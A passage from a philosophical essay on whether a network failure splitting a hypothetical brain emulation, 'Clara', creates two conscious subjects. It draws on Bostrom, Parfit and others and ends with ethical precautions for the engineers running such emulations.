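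This step is open to doubt. Bayne and the philosopher Jesse Prinz both hold that early processing becomes conscious only through wider activity in the brain. The twins do not share most of that activity, so each could have her own pain. Cochrane replies that even if early processing needs wider activity to become conscious, that activity may not change where the experience is located. He admits that no practical test of the twins could settle the matter.

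If the twins do share a pain, two subjects can have one experience in common, which would make Lockwood's partial unity easier to accept. The shared pain would be felt together with Krista's other experiences and with Tatiana's, although those other experiences would not all be felt together.

The twins also suggest that a link can carry a lot of information between two brains without making them one subject. So if only a few of Clara's callosal messages came back, we couldn't safely assume that her unity had returned. But the comparison is loose, because each twin has a whole brain and has always lived with the bridge, while Clara's hemispheres would regain a much larger connection that they had used all her life.

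### Whether rejoining ends anyone

If Schechter's view is right, there were two subjects during the failure and only one afterwards, so it may seem that somebody has died. Zohny and Savulescu discuss this danger for people who might one day use technology to merge their minds. They distinguish psychological connectedness, meaning direct links such as memories and intentions, from continuity, meaning an overlapping chain of such links. They suggest that a sudden merger could break the connectedness and be "a kind of death", whereas a gradual one might preserve it.

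Clara's hemispheres rejoin suddenly, but this can disrupt very little. They shared a whole life until ten seconds earlier, and both keep their memories and plans. Her right hemisphere might lose a brief intention, such as picking up the key again, if the left wanted to do something else. I would not call that a death, since people lose brief intentions whenever someone distracts them.

The same merger after ten years apart would be much more worrying. Each half might have its own friends, opinions and ambitions, and one could dominate the other after they rejoined. According to lecture notes on Parfit from MIT OpenCourseWare, it is much less plausible that there is only one person if the division is permanent and each half forms its own memories.

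The length of a split matters mainly because it gives the halves time to diverge. If both halves slept dreamlessly through a ten-year split, rejoining them would put almost nothing at risk. A ten-second split in which only one half felt terror might leave more to reconcile.

The two halves of an emulation can be separate subjects without diverging. On a view like Schechter's, even two very similar sets of experiences could stop forming one perspective as soon as the link fails. The outage presumably has to last some minimum time, since a millisecond seems too short for an experience, but ten seconds is long enough for a conscious thought on each side.

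### Whether two copies feel twice as much

When the link fails between two full copies, there may be two subjects even if both think the same thoughts. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) uses "Duplication" for the view that two identical brains have two experiences, and "Unification" for the view that they have only one. He supports Duplication with an ethical argument. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so we could not object to the copying on the grounds that it adds pain.

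The argument becomes stronger if the universe is infinite, because every possible state of a human brain would then almost certainly exist somewhere already. According to Unification, nobody could cause any new pain, since an identical pain would exist anyway. Bostrom thinks we should reject a view with this result. A defender could answer that an uncomfortable consequence does not make a view false, but it also seems odd for your experience to depend on a brain in a distant galaxy.

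Zuboff, who wrote the story about the scattered brain, defends Unification. He imagines two identical brains on opposite sides of an operating table. Surgeons swap matching pieces until all the matter of each brain is on the other side. If you were one of the brains, no single swap would have moved you across the table, so he concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there could be two identical experiences throughout, one on each side, regardless of which one we call yours.

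Bostrom imagines splitting a computer that runs a conscious program to find out when one mind becomes two. He divides each wire lengthwise with a thin layer of insulation, then moves the two halves apart. He thinks the second mind appears when the insulation goes in, although the currents flow just as before. Without the insulation, current blocked in one half of a wire would have flowed through the other half. With it, the two computers could respond differently to different inputs.

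Whether the network failure creates a second Clara therefore depends on how the backup works:

- If the standby machine only stores her state, it runs no second mind until the failure makes it start.
- If both machines run her separately with the same inputs, there were already two streams of experience before the failure.
- If the machines compare results at every step and both continue from an agreed result, there may be one stream until the link fails.

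In the last case, losing the link would have the same effect as Bostrom's insulation. In an earlier draft of his paper, Bostrom says that if parts of a computer are insulated for only part of a run, we should count what they compute during that time. Ten seconds of separation would then produce ten extra seconds of experience. He also argues that unreliable components could, in some cases, produce a fractional number of identical experiences.

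If a network failure split Clara by neurons, it would divide her processing between two places without adding any, because her hemispheres are not copies of each other. The split therefore need not double her experience.

Discarding one of two full copies afterwards raises a further problem. Parfit compared a similar case to taking a sleeping pill that makes people forget the half-hour before they fall asleep. Speaks explains that someone who has taken the pill is on a branch of their life that they will never remember, yet most people do not find this terrifying. If the two Claras have been apart for only ten seconds, discarding one might be no worse for her than forgetting those seconds.

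The comparison is less reassuring for the Clara who is about to be discarded. The person who took the pill wakes up in the same body, but this Clara's machine stops. If she became a separate person when the link failed, stopping her for good would end a person's life, even though another person with nearly all her memories would live on. Parfit describes David Lewis's alternative view, that there were two people all along who shared everything until the split. On that view, one of them would still lose her future.

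### Precautions

Stopping both machines is the safest default because it is acceptable on all of these views. It creates no second subject and leaves no conflicting memories to merge. It is a poor choice only when freezing would be dangerous, such as when Clara is controlling a vehicle, and even then a simple automatic system could stop the vehicle.

If her hemispheres have to keep running apart, the precautions depend on the view:

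- On Schechter's view, the right hemisphere may be a subject in distress that cannot speak. Engineers should monitor both sides and stop the run if either shows signs of suffering.
- On Bayne's view, they should above all protect the links to the shared thalamus and brainstem, which keep consciousness continuous.
- If unity comes in degrees, a weak link is better than none, so they should keep sending whatever messages they can.
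- If the right hemisphere is an automaton, none of this is needed for its sake, but it costs little compared with the harm if that view is wrong.

When each machine holds a full copy of the emulation, the most useful precaution is to prevent a second copy from starting by mistake. LINBIT recommends adding a third computer as a tiebreaker, so that a machine may continue only if it can reach more than half of the group. This rule doesn't suit an emulation whose neurons are divided among the machines, because even a majority of them would run an incomplete brain.

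If Duplication is true, preventing a second run matters most when Clara is in pain. If Unification is true, an identical second run would add no experience, but the copies would stop being identical as soon as they received different inputs. If both copies have already run, engineers should pause them when the link returns and save both states. This lets the engineers decide later whether to merge the copies, restart both or keep one in storage, without destroying anyone in the meantime.

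Clara could also leave instructions in advance. Zohny and Savulescu suggest such directives for people who merge their minds, but point out that the merged person might no longer agree with the instructions. The risk is small after ten seconds apart, because her values will hardly have changed. After ten years, both Claras might reject what the original asked for, and engineers should not treat her old instructions as consent from either of them.
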